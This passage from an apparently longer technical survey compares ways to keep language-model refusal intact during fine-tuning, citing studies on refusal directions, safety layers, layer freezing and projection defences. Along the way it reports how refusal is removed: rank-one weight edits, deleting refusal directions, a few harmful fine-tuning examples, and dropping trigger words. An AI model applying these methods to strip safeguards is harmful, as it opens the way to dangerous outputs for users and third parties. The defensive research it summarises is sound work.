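A rank-one edit to each matrix that writes into the residual stream achieves the same removal. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B reached 79.9% without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. With the system prompt, something other than that one direction apparently still blocked most requests.

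In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted directions in the outputs of each weight matrix of Llama-2-7B-chat. They recorded the inputs X that each matrix W receives while the model writes refusals, and took the main directions of WX. Deleting only the top direction from each matrix cut average accuracy on six general tasks from 0.58 to 0.38, so those directions evidently affect much more than refusals.

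They therefore computed the main directions for ordinary instructions as well, and deleted only the part of the refusal component that lay at right angles to them:

ΔW = (I − Π_u)Π_s W.

Here Π_s projects onto the top refusal directions and Π_u onto the top directions for ordinary instructions. With 6 refusal directions and 96 ordinary ones, the attack success rate rose from about zero to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 0.58. Across the settings tested, changes with a rank below 100 out of 4,096 (about 2.5%) were enough to break refusal while reducing accuracy only a little.

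Protecting only 6 or 100 directions may not preserve refusal, because the calculation deliberately leaves out directions that refusal shares with ordinary language, and fine-tuning can damage refusal through those too. Wei and colleagues also tested protection directly, but on individual weights instead of directions. Deleting under 3% of the weights had destroyed refusal. Yet when they froze the 67% of weights most important for safety and fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate still reached 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Freezing helped more with only 10 examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights.

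### Training refusal in

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using either full fine-tuning or rank-1 LoRA adapters on the MLP matrices. The adapters made the models about as safe on 310 harmful requests as full fine-tuning did, and kept scores in mathematics, science and coding much closer to the original. Among the ranks they tried on the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on a mathematics competition, and one of the best between safety and accuracy on science questions.

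Full fine-tuning changed the weights in far more directions than it needed to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that the stable rank of the weight changes was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Stable rank is ‖ΔW‖_F² divided by the squared spectral norm, and it roughly counts directions while giving little weight to small ones. "Rank 1" means one direction per matrix, so the 14B model's adapter, which covers three MLP matrices in each of 48 layers, contains 144 separate rank-one updates.

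Their explanation comes from a linear regression model in which an existing skill and a new task occupy perpendicular subspaces. If the adapter rank exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, the added loss on the existing skill is at most about

C × Δ / (stable rank of the existing skill's weights),

where C is the loss from always predicting zero. LoRA should therefore do least harm when the new task needs few directions and the existing skill is spread over many. Consistent with this, LoRA gave no useful trade-off when they safety-trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and measured simpler language tasks instead of reasoning. One small model is thin support, however, and the theory assumes that safety and capability are perpendicular, which other researchers dispute.

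In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for that assumption. They trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) paired with safe answers, with no general data. The table shows the attack success rate on one jailbreak benchmark and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success: before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | MMLU: before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
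|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 56.8% | 53.4% | 6.3% |

Mou and colleagues report that the LoRA safety updates are largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights, more so than updates from training on code or finance. That would explain why adding refusal reduces accuracy only slightly. Later task training could still alter refusal, because the task update need not be orthogonal to the safety update. Mou and colleagues also studied refusal added to a chat model that had already had safety training, whereas a constraint has to protect whatever the original training produced.

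### Evidence for several directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for regions of directions that control refusal. It trains perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_n so that every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_n b_n with no negative coefficients strengthens refusal. These combinations form a cone rather than a full subspace, because reversing a vector would weaken refusal. To test each cone, the researchers sampled 256 vectors from it, removed each one separately from the model's activations and measured attack success. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

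This is compatible with the single-direction result. If refusal relies on several directions together, deleting any one can break it. A constraint that protects only one of the five would then leave refusal exposed to changes in the other four. Fine-tuning is usually milder than deleting a direction, so this is a reason for caution more than a proof that all five need protection.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant refusal direction and several smaller ones. The smaller directions represented features such as hypothetical stories and role-play, and they promoted or suppressed the dominant one. Removing certain trigger words from harmful requests weakened these directions and got past the model's refusal training. A projector that covers only the dominant direction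 could therefore leave a model less able to recognise a harmful request presented as fiction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's ability or unclear. Each category has its own direction, although the safety-related ones lie closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but deleting directions leaves several components of refusal in place. The paper attributes these results to a shared core plus features specific to each category, which mostly affect the style of the refusal. A projector built from one kind of harmful prompt may capture the core but miss some of the category-specific features.

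The number of dimensions also appears to differ between models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples until they stopped refusing. Replacing the damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the original model brought refusal back to 85–100%. They then restored only the strongest direction of the difference between the two models' activations. In OLMo-2-13B, this brought refusal back to 82% at one layer and 100% at another, close to the full replacement. Refusal reached only 17% in Yi-1.5-9B and between 0% and 35% across four tests on Llama-3.1-8B. These results come from individual fine-tuned models and 40 prompts each, but the gap between OLMo and the others is large.

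Lee and colleagues also repeated the deletion test on undamaged models, where removing one direction cut refusal from 92–99% to 2–6%. But writing the original refusal direction back into a damaged Llama-3.1-8B recovered at most 37%.

### Does a separate safety subspace exist?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that no set of directions belongs to safety alone. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took their candidate safety subspaces from the main directions of two weight differences: the aligned chat model's weights minus its base model's, as in Safe LoRA, and the base model's weights after training on safe answers minus its weights before.

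In one experiment, each aligned model was fine-tuned separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. Each weight update was then projected onto the candidate subspace, spanned by the top directions of a weight difference, and onto an equally large subspace spanned by randomly chosen directions from the same difference. Both subspaces kept about the same share of the update's energy, but the top directions had more effect on behaviour.

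The next table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the fine-tuned model's gain in mathematics accuracy and how much of its rise in harmfulness remained after the projection. Each subspace is made of a quarter of the available directions.

| Model | Accuracy gain kept: top directions | Random directions | Harmfulness rise kept: top directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
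| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify both useful and harmful training. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three models, the top directions' advantage over random ones is clearly larger for harmfulness than for accuracy, so the subspace may be somewhat specific to safety there. The accuracy gains are small and rounded to two decimals, so percentages based on them are rough, but the top directions plainly affect general learning as well as safety.

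In the reverse experiment, 20% of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, hoping to discard the harm and keep the mathematics. Both fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing the top ones hurt accuracy more and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. (The tables printed for this experiment carry the label "parallel", and their scores rise with the size of the subspace, so they appear to show what happens when the subspace is kept.)

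A third test compared weight updates directly. For each update, Ponkshe and colleagues took the smallest set of directions holding a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold two such sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, since both change safety. In every layer of every model, some other pair overlapped more. The shared training recipe may explain part of this. The mathematics and harmful updates both came from one short run on the same aligned model with the same settings, whereas the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training.

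Finally, they compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts of the same size. All pairs of sets overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. The result held for earlier tokens and when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset replaced one of the sets being compared.

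This measure cannot rule out a single direction dedicated to refusal. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions have an overlap of 0.99, even if the one direction they don't share decides whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace carries only safety.

The objection is more serious for Safe LoRA, which relies on such a weight difference, than for GuardSpace, whose projector works whether or not other prompts use the same directions. For GuardSpace, the overlap mainly means that protecting each extra direction is likely to reduce task performance more.

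### Preserving the direction and preserving safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether engineers could monitor a fine-tuned model by checking that its refusal direction still points the same way. They used the models they had fine-tuned on three harmless tasks in a row. In some runs they also replayed 500 safety examples during training, teaching the model either to give supplied answers (supervised replay) or to match the original model's output scores (distillation). They then extracted each model's refusal direction with the difference-in-means method and calculated its cosine similarity to the original model's, where 1 means an identical direction.

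| Training | Mistral-7B: similarity | Mistral-7B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: similarity | Llama-3-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |

On Mistral, the model that kept its direction almost intact answered 46.7% of harmful requests, while the one whose direction moved furthest answered 1.0%. Part of the reason is that the original Mistral was already unsafe, so a method that preserves its behaviour preserves that too. The comparison between task-only training and supervised replay avoids this problem. Both moved the direction by about the same amount, with opposite effects on safety. On Llama, task-only training left the direction closer to the original than supervised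 replay did, yet it produced by far the least safe model. (Supervised replay also made both models refuse more harmless requests.)

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then deleted each model's own refusal direction to see whether refusal still depended on it. In Llama, this removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Replay had evidently taught the model to refuse in a way that did not depend on the extracted direction. The similarity score measures how far one representation has moved, so it cannot replace testing the model's answers.

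### Repairing a model by removing directions

Another approach is to leave training unconstrained and remove the damaging part of the update afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this with rank-16 LoRA adapters on the four attention matrices, trained for three epochs on 5 to 100 harmful examples. They deleted the two largest singular directions from each matrix's update. Wherever training had broken refusal, this restored it to 76–100% across four models. Deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%, although they did not match the amount of energy removed in the two cases.

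The repair weakened under ordinary changes to training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate in the basic setup, 74% when the adapter covered all seven matrices in each layer, and 35% when that wider adapter trained for eight epochs. An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely.

The share of energy in the top two directions was not enough to predict how well removing them would work. It rose from 50% to 61% between one epoch and eight, which alone would suggest a better repair, but the average size of the update more than tripled. Based on those averages, the squared size of what remained after the repair grew roughly ninefold. Absolute size matters as well as proportions, as it does in the projector's leakage bound.

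Lee and colleagues also could not determine the necessary rank from the spectrum. They trained nine adapters on 100 examples each, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful, and looked for the smallest number of directions they could remove to restore at least 80% of the original refusal rate. In three of these adapters, the top two directions together held 66–67% of the energy, but the number that had to be removed was one in the first, two in the second and four in the third. Removing four directions was enough in all nine adapters.

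At the smallest rank that worked, the nine adapters kept on average 98% of their gain in the probability the model assigned to the reference answers, but only 28% of their gain in ROUGE-L, which scores how closely the model's written answers match those references. The ROUGE-L figure is based on only 50 generated answers per adapter, but it suggests that the leading directions of the update contained much of the task learning as well as the damage.

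### What this means for the protected rank

The rank that is enough to install refusal, the rank that is enough to remove it and the rank a constraint must protect (k) are three different quantities. One direction per matrix was enough to train refusal into reasoning models, and one direction was often enough to remove it from chat models, but neither result determines k.

The difference arises because k counts output directions in one kind of constraint and input directions in the other. Suppose a matrix W writes into the residual stream and r̂ is the refusal direction there. For an input x, fine-tuning changes the amount written along r̂ by r̂ᵀΔWx. An output-side projection like SaLoRA's, with r̂ as its only blocked direction, would hold this change at zero for every input. An input-side constraint has to block every input direction in which harmful prompts have sizeable components. There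 may be hundreds or thousands of them, even if refusal itself occupies one direction in the output.

Blocking only the output direction protects just one step in producing a refusal, though it appears to restrict fine-tuning much less. Suppose r̂ᵀW = (1, 0) and a harmful prompt reaches the matrix as (1, 0), so W writes 1 along r̂. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the same prompt arrives as (0.2, 0.9), W writes only 0.2, even though the update to W obeyed the constraint. Later layers must also turn the signal into a refusal, and Guo and colleagues locate the failure there.

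Counts such as one, five or six are therefore poor choices for k in a method like GuardSpace, and a limit on leakage is still a better way to choose it.

The direction-finding results can still help because an energy cutoff may miss directions that matter for refusal but carry little energy. For each matrix, the engineer can compute the difference between its mean inputs on harmful and harmless prompts, scale it to length 1 and multiply it by P. If the result is close to zero, the constraint already covers this direction. If not, the engineer can add it to the protected set. Adding a separate direction for each of 11 categories of harmful request would raise k by at most 11 out of 4,096, which restricts the new task very little, though none of these experiments tested this addition.

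## Choosing the layers to protect

Besides deciding how many directions to protect in each matrix, an engineer has to decide which of the model's layers to constrain. Constraining all of them is the safest choice in principle, but it leaves no layer fully free to learn the new task, and it takes memory. A projector for one MLP down-projection in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 rows and columns, so 32 of them hold about 3.9 billion numbers, more than half as many as the model itself. Several research groups have reported that refusal depends mainly on a few neighbouring layers, which would allow a much smaller constraint. Tests of that idea have had mixed results. (Layer numbers below start from 0, so Llama-2-7B has layers 0 to 31.)

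### How drift enters a partly protected model

A projector's guarantee holds only while harmful prompts reach its matrix as the same vectors, so training other layers without projectors can undermine it.

Peng and colleagues use a short expansion to separate the effect of changed inputs from that of changed weights. Let W₀ be a matrix's original weights and h₀ its original input on a harmful prompt, and let ΔW and Δh be the changes that fine-tuning makes to each. The output then changes by

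(W₀ + ΔW)(h₀ + Δh) − W₀h₀ = W₀Δh + ΔWh₀ + ΔWΔh.

The activation part, W₀Δh, comes from the old weights acting on a shifted input. The weight part, ΔWh₀, comes from the new weights acting on the old input. Peng and colleagues drop the product ΔWΔh because it is small when both changes are small. (If a nonlinear function follows the matrix, they also multiply each entry by that function's slope.)

A projector removes only the weight part, because Ph₀ is close to zero. The activation part keeps its full size because it doesn't involve ΔW. The product becomes ΔWPΔh, which depends on the part of the drift outside the protected directions.

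Suppose a layer has weights W₀ = (2, 1) and a harmful prompt gives it the input h₀ = (1, 0), so its output is 2. The constraint protects the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning adds the permitted update ΔW = (0, −0.5). The output stays at 2 if the input doesn't change. But if an unprotected earlier layer shifts the input to (0.7, 0.4), the output falls to 1.6. Half of the 0.4 drop comes from W₀Δh and half from ΔWΔh, so ΔWΔh is not always small enough to ignore.

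For a fixed prompt, the activations at a layer can change only if fine-tuning has changed the embeddings or some weight earlier in the model. Activation drift therefore depends on weight drift, although Peng and colleagues describe the two as independent. At a protected layer, the activation part measures the effect of changes to the unprotected weights below it.

The position of the constrained layers therefore matters, as well as their number. If the constraint covers everything from the embeddings to layer 17, activations on the recorded prompts stay nearly fixed through layer 17, and only later layers can change the answer. If it covers only layers 6 to 12, layers 0 to 5 can still change the input to those layers, and layers 13 to 31 can change how their output is processed.

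Protecting only some layers can still help a lot. CWAC projects the MLP down-projection only in "intermediate layers", which Peng and colleagues do not list. There may have been few of them, since CWAC used 1.8 GB more GPU memory than ordinary fine-tuning, enough for about seven such projectors in 16-bit numbers. The table gives the harmful score averaged over three harmless fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | No defence | Projection only | Projection and activation penalty |
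|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

(The 14.5 is the mean of the three task scores. Peng and colleagues print an average of 17.82, which does not match them.)

Projection alone removed roughly two thirds of the harm, even though drift could enter from every unprotected matrix. Adding a penalty on activation drift helped on three models, as expected from the decomposition, but made Mistral less safe. On harmless data, then, leaving matrices unprotected seems to do less damage than it could in the worst case.

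### Locating a band of safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the most direct procedure for choosing a band of layers. They report that a small set of contiguous middle layers is crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. Baek describes the procedure in a slide presentation on the paper.

Li, Yao and colleagues first run harmless and harmful prompts through the model and record the activation vector after each layer at the last token position, which has received information from the whole prompt. They then pair the prompts and compute the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors at every layer. If the model treats harmful prompts differently, the vectors of a harmless and a harmful prompt should become less similar than those of two harmless prompts. A clear gap between these two kinds of pair appears in the middle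 of the network, and the layers where it appears give a rough band to protect.

To refine the band, they use the model's tendency to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. They multiply the weights of the candidate layers by a factor above 1 and count these mistaken refusals, which should increase if the layers matter for safety. They then widen the range one layer at a time. If an added layer has little to do with safety, amplifying it weakens the effect and the count stops rising, which marks the edge of the band. As a check, they also use a factor below 1, which makes the model less safe.

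| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 |

"Middle" is a loose description for the two Llama models, whose bands lie entirely in the lower half.

Li, Yao and colleagues used these bands in a defence called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the safety layers and trains all the others. They report that it preserves safety much better than full fine-tuning while keeping task performance. Peng and colleagues later ran SPPFT as a baseline in the harmless-data experiment above. It reduced the average harmful score to between 23 and 35 on the four models, well below the score with no defence but above the score with projection alone in every case. Peng and colleagues do not say which layers they froze in Mistral-7B and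 Gemma-2-9B, for which Li, Yao and colleagues published no bands.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to the same four models and could not identify any safety layers. They also tested three methods that look for smaller units, such as individual weights or neurons. For each method, they used ten safety datasets and divided the number of units found with all ten by the number found with at least one. This overlap would be 1 if every dataset gave the same units, but it was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases. They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a safety region that is independent of the dataset used.

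That measure is strict, because it counts a unit as a disagreement even when nine of the ten sets include it. If each set picks out 100 units, of which 80 are common to all and 20 are unique to that set, the overlap is 80 divided by 280, or 0.29. So a low score does not rule out a substantial stable core. The failure to find any layer band is harder to discount, and an engineer should therefore check a published band on the model in question before using it.

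It is also unclear whether a band that recognises harmful prompts is the right place to protect refusal. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in each of six original models, then applied it to versions that no longer refused after harmful fine-tuning. The chance that the probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one was still between 75% and 99.5%. Base models without safety training separated the two almost as well as the chat models did, at 91–94% compared with 95–98%. Much of the ability to tell such prompts apart seems to come from general pretraining and to survive the loss of refusal. Harmful fine-tuning did shift the probe's scores, so the original threshold often misclassified the prompts even though their ranking survived.

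This seems to conflict with the conclusion Li, Yao and colleagues drew from comparing chat models with base models, that the safety layers emerge through alignment. Both findings can be true, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors while a probe can pick out a single direction. Safety training may therefore enlarge a distinction that the base model already represents.

### Transplants and other evidence on depth

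Copying weights between models tests depth more directly than comparing activations. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained for safety and one not. They copied selected layers from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how often the resulting hybrid refused harmful prompts. Their main test used 90 harmful prompts, 30 from each of three benchmarks, that the safety-trained model had refused and the other model had answered.

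| Layers copied | Refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 6 | 1 |
| Middle five | 21 | 0 |
| Last five | 13 | 0 |
| First half | 29 | 30 |
| Second half | 38 | 2 |

In the Llama pair, the first half of the network transferred nearly all the refusal that either half could, but neither the first five layers nor the middle five transferred much on their own. In the Qwen-based pair, both halves contributed, but the second contributed more.

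Zong and colleagues then focused on MLP weights, which transferred more refusal than attention weights did. They divided these weights into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, always choosing the block that produced the most refusals. They ran this search once for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and layers 8–11 were added first in all six. Those layers fall inside the published safety bands for both Llama chat models, which modestly supports the idea that this depth matters.

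However, the blocks' effects did not simply add up. In five of the six searches, adding another block at some point reduced the number of refusals, and a selection of six blocks often did better than the full set. The drift decomposition suggests that this happens because a copied block receives inputs from layers it was never trained with, so its output can be wrong even if its weights are right. A block that has no effect when copied alone may therefore still be necessary in the complete model, and one that transfers refusal well may not be enough to preserve it.

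Research on neurons suggests that earlier layers matter for safety. SafeNeuron, one of the methods that Li, Su and colleagues retested, treats a row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and looks for neurons that matter for every harmful prompt in a sample. These "safety neurons" make up less than 1% of the parameters and work together in the first several layers of the model. Some of them may only process language in general. When Li, Su and colleagues removed the neurons that ordinary instructions also relied on, the overlap between the sets found from different samples fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. Protecting general language processing may still be necessary, since harmful prompts need it too, but finding it in early layers does not show that the model decides to refuse there.

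*Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a LessWrong post, found no indispensable layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its experiment computed a separate refusal direction for each layer and removed each direction only at its own layer. Skipping layer 12 did not change the result, although removing layer 12's direction at every layer did suppress refusal.

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different measurements. Prompts may visibly diverge in layers 6–12, a transplant may have the most effect in layers 8–11, and all later processing may depend on the first few layers. None of these findings establishes which layers an engineer must protect during training. The only way to find out is to protect some layers and train the rest.

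### Freezing everything up to the transition depth

Lee and colleagues did this on six chat models from four families. To measure how deep the damage went, they replaced a damaged model's activations with the original's, one layer at a time, for the prompt and every token of the answer. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer where replacing the activations restores at least half as many refusals as replacing them at the last layer.

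In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, replacing activations with the originals at layer 12 restored refusal on 0–5% of harmful prompts, compared with 77–91% at layer 15. Activations from a harmless prompt restored no more than 10% at any depth, so the intervention was not merely disrupting harmful answers. Layers above this abrupt transition had also changed during training, but they still produced refusals when they received the original activations.

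To test whether protecting the layers up to the transition would protect refusal, Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze the first 18 of the 32 layers (0–17). As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of each model. The table gives results after training on 100 harmful examples, with ranges over three runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, with freeze | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe answers, with freeze | Unsafe answers, control freeze |
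|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

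Freezing did not preserve explicit refusals on any model, but it made the answers less harmful, especially on OLMo-2-13B. The control freeze mostly did not have this effect. Across the six models, the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe even though they contained no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning, often after restating the request. A refusal count of zero therefore somewhat understates the benefit of the freeze.

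In the Llama experiment, freezing layers 0–17 keeps the input to layer 18 exactly the same for every prompt. The activation part of the drift is therefore zero there, and changes in the 14 layers above must account for the whole loss of refusal. When Lee and colleagues measured the transition again in this model, it had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Freezing only layers 0–5 had left it at 15, and freezing layers 0–23 moved it to about 29 or 30. Training undid refusal in a different place, and updates to the matrices that remained trainable grew to an average of about 1.6 times their usual size, although the total update shrank. The full series of freezes covers only Llama-3.1-8B, but the transition also ended up above the frozen layers in the other five models.

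Freezing still more layers gave uneven results. With only the last one or two layers trainable, refusal still fell to 13% or less on four models. On the two OLMo models it stayed between 33% and 96%, and was higher with one trainable layer than with two. With only the first four layers trainable, refusal fell to 32% or less on all six models. If only a middle band of layers is protected, training the layers before or after it can therefore still reduce refusal.

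Lee and colleagues also tested the published SPPFT bands, using full fine-tuning to match the original method. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates on the four models fell from more than 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere gave about the same result. This suggests that Li, Yao and colleagues' bands protect no better than other layers when the training data is openly harmful. It does not contradict their results on ordinary data, where refusal is much easier to preserve.

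### Accidental contamination and deliberate attacks

Freezing worked much better with fewer harmful examples. Lee and colleagues report these refusal rates for the models where they could make the comparison.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze up to the transition | Control freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |
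| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

Freezing layers kept refusal near its original level on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and the position of the frozen layers clearly mattered. On Yi, freezing the other end of the network worked almost as well, so the benefit may have come from training fewer layers. On Llama, freezing still preserved refusal with ten harmful examples but not with 25.

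A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to receive useful data with a few harmful examples mixed in. Lee and colleagues tested this case on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 training examples. When 5% were harmful, the model trained with the freeze learned the task and still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 0–10% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the freeze, refusal fell to 8–14% when 15% of the examples were harmful, and to 0–4% when 35% were.

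The percentages may not carry over to larger datasets, because 5% of 100 is only five examples, the same number that the freeze withstood when the data was entirely harmful. In a set of 10,000 examples, 5% would be 500. Because the total was always 100, the experiment does not show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters.

Peng and colleagues provide some evidence at a larger scale. They mixed harmful examples into SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) and GSM8K. Their default dataset has 5,000 examples, so a 5% share of harmful examples would be about 250 if they kept that size. The table gives harmful scores.

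| Model and task | Harmful share | No defence | SPPFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 5% | 72.7 | 40.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 20% | 74.9 | 57.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 5% | 68.8 | 17.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 20% | 82.5 | 26.5 | 10.0 |

Lee and colleagues found a near-total loss of refusal, but SPPFT did far better here, at least on Llama-3-8B. The large amount of harmless data may have limited the damage, and the two groups measured different things. As the table of freezes shows, a model can stop using standard refusals while a good share of its answers remain safe. In both sets of results, protection weakens as the share of harmful data grows.

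That trend matters little when a customer's data contains a few bad examples by mistake, but a great deal when the customer wants to remove the refusals and can choose how many harmful examples to include. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing helps against accidental contamination but not against someone who controls the fraction of harmful examples. Any such constraint also works only when the company controls the training run, since a person who holds the weights can train without it.

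Knowing which layers are safety-sensitive can also help engineers remove harmful examples from the training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes a method that finds these layers and uses their activations to detect examples likely to weaken refusals, including examples that look harmless. Removing those examples before training reduced the loss of safety, and an engineer could combine such a filter with a weight constraint.

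### From freezing to projection

Freezing a layer protects it more strongly than projecting its updates, but leaves less room to learn the task. A frozen matrix cannot change, so its output for any given input stays the same as before training. A projected matrix can still learn in every unprotected direction, but its output is guaranteed to be preserved only for the recorded prompts and others with similar activations.

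Projection can therefore fail in the same layers where freezing fails. Suppose an engineer projects layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B and trains layers 18–31 freely. The update that removed refusal when layers 0–17 were frozen is still possible, because leaving a projected layer unchanged satisfies its constraint. Ordinary training might not reach that exact update, but the projection does not prevent it. The same argument applies to a projector that covers only a published SPPFT band.

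The successes of freezing carry over less easily to projection. Freezing withstood five harmful examples, but it kept the lower layers unchanged for every prompt. Projection would let those layers change on prompts unlike the recorded ones, which might make it a weaker defense. But it would also let them keep learning the task, which might reduce the pressure on the layers above. Lee and colleagues did not test this kind of projector, so the five-example result is not evidence that one would work.

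They also could not test the projector's main advantage, that it can cover every layer. Freezing every layer would stop all learning, but projecting every trained matrix lets the model adapt while still constraining the upper layers that took over in the Llama experiment. The closest evidence is an ablation in GuardSpace where a tenth of the training data was harmful and projecting every trained matrix kept unsafe answers at 3.6%. If Zhang and colleagues used their usual 1,000 training examples, about 100 were harmful, the number at which freezing failed on all six models. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in model, training data and safety measure.

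Protecting every layer could still fail in a similar way, because the damage could move to other directions instead of other layers. Training that cannot use the protected directions may make larger changes in the unprotected ones, as it did in the unfrozen layers. Larger updates also raise the bound on leakage. The model's safety would be most at risk on harmful prompts unlike the recorded ones.

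A partial constraint may be enough to defend against accidental contamination, as CWAC's results suggest. If the engineer wants the projector's guarantee to hold for the whole model, every matrix should be either projected or frozen. When memory is short, the engineer could, for example, put adapters only in layers 16–31, each with its own projector, and freeze layers 0–15. This halves the number of projectors and prevents drift from the lower layers, but those layers cannot learn anything from the new task.

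## Choosing the weight matrices within a layer

Within a layer, the engineer can project every matrix that fine-tuning trains or only a few of them. CWAC projects only the MLP down-projection.

### What each projector holds fixed

For each matrix, the table shows what a projector on that matrix keeps nearly constant on the recorded harmful prompts, as long as the matrix's input stays constant.

| Matrix | Input | Input size, Llama-2-7B | What stays nearly constant |
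|---|---|---|---|
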